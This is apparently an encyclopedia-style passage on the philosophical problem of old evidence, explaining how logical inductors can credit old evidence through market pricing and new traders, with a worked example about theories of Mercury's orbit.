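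Philosophers have continued to debate the problem of old evidence. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Eells found flaws in Garber's arguments in 1990. Later versions of Garber's approach, by Sprenger and by Hartmann and Fitelson in 2015, also cover theories that make the evidence likely without entailing it. Kinney argues in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* (2019) that these versions are either unsound or poorly motivated. In *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* (2023), Fleisher prefers a different solution, in which a person's beliefs form separate fragments that are not all accessible at once.

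### Does a logical inductor give credit for old evidence?

Garber considered and rejected an alternative that resembles a logical inductor. In it, coherence is only a long-term goal, and someone who learns that T entails e raises Pr(e | T) to 1 and then makes their other beliefs as coherent as they can. Garber objected that this doesn't determine whether T becomes more or less probable, and that it treats logical discoveries differently from observations. He also objected that it requires no change when e is already certain, because Pr(e | T) is then already 1.

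The first two objections don't apply to the 2016 algorithm. It always calculates definite new prices, and it can receive observations through the deductive process just as it receives theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest, for example, reserving some basic sentences for the bits of a webcam image. The third objection still applies to the limiting probabilities, which obey Bayes' theorem. Any credit for old evidence therefore has to come before the limit, while the inductor's prices are still adjusting to what the theory implies.

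Suppose a program can quickly write down a long series of theories about gravity, each of which needs a lengthy calculation to find what it implies for Mercury. The deductive process has already released the observed orbit, and only one theory in a hundred matches it. Each theory costs 0.4 cents before its calculation. Afterwards, the 99 in every hundred that fail cost almost nothing, because the process has refuted them. If the one that matches stayed at 0.4 cents, a trader could profit by selling every theory before its calculation and buying it back afterwards. The average price of the matching theories has to rise to about 40 cents so that neither this strategy nor its reverse is profitable.

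So a logical inductor gives credit for old evidence when it meets many similar cases and can finish one calculation before the next begins. The theorems don't determine the initial 0.4 cents, and they allow the price of any single theory, such as general relativity, to rise or fall when its calculation finishes.

In this example the theories already had prices, whereas Einstein's was new. One can instead represent a new theory by a new trader. The 2016 algorithm adds one trader a day and gives it no credit for profits it would have made earlier. This can make a large difference. In the betting market that Beygelzimer and colleagues studied, a newcomer might start with a thousandth of the wealth of an established trader who gives every event a probability of 50%. If the newcomer's theory correctly implies the last 20 outcomes, full credit for them would multiply its relative wealth by 2^20,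 or about a million. Without that credit, it has to predict about ten more events correctly to catch up.

A trader can still use old evidence in choosing its bets. Some trader on the list goes through the known data, tests as many theories as its time limit allows, and bets on the simplest one that fits. This trader can bet on a theory the first day it considers it, and the market has to learn from those bets or lose money to the trader without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as only a weak solution to the problem of old evidence. They think a strong solution would also explain how to come up with new theories, which was the hard part of Einstein's work. A logical inductor finds its theories "by sheer brute force", going through every polynomial-time method of detecting patterns.
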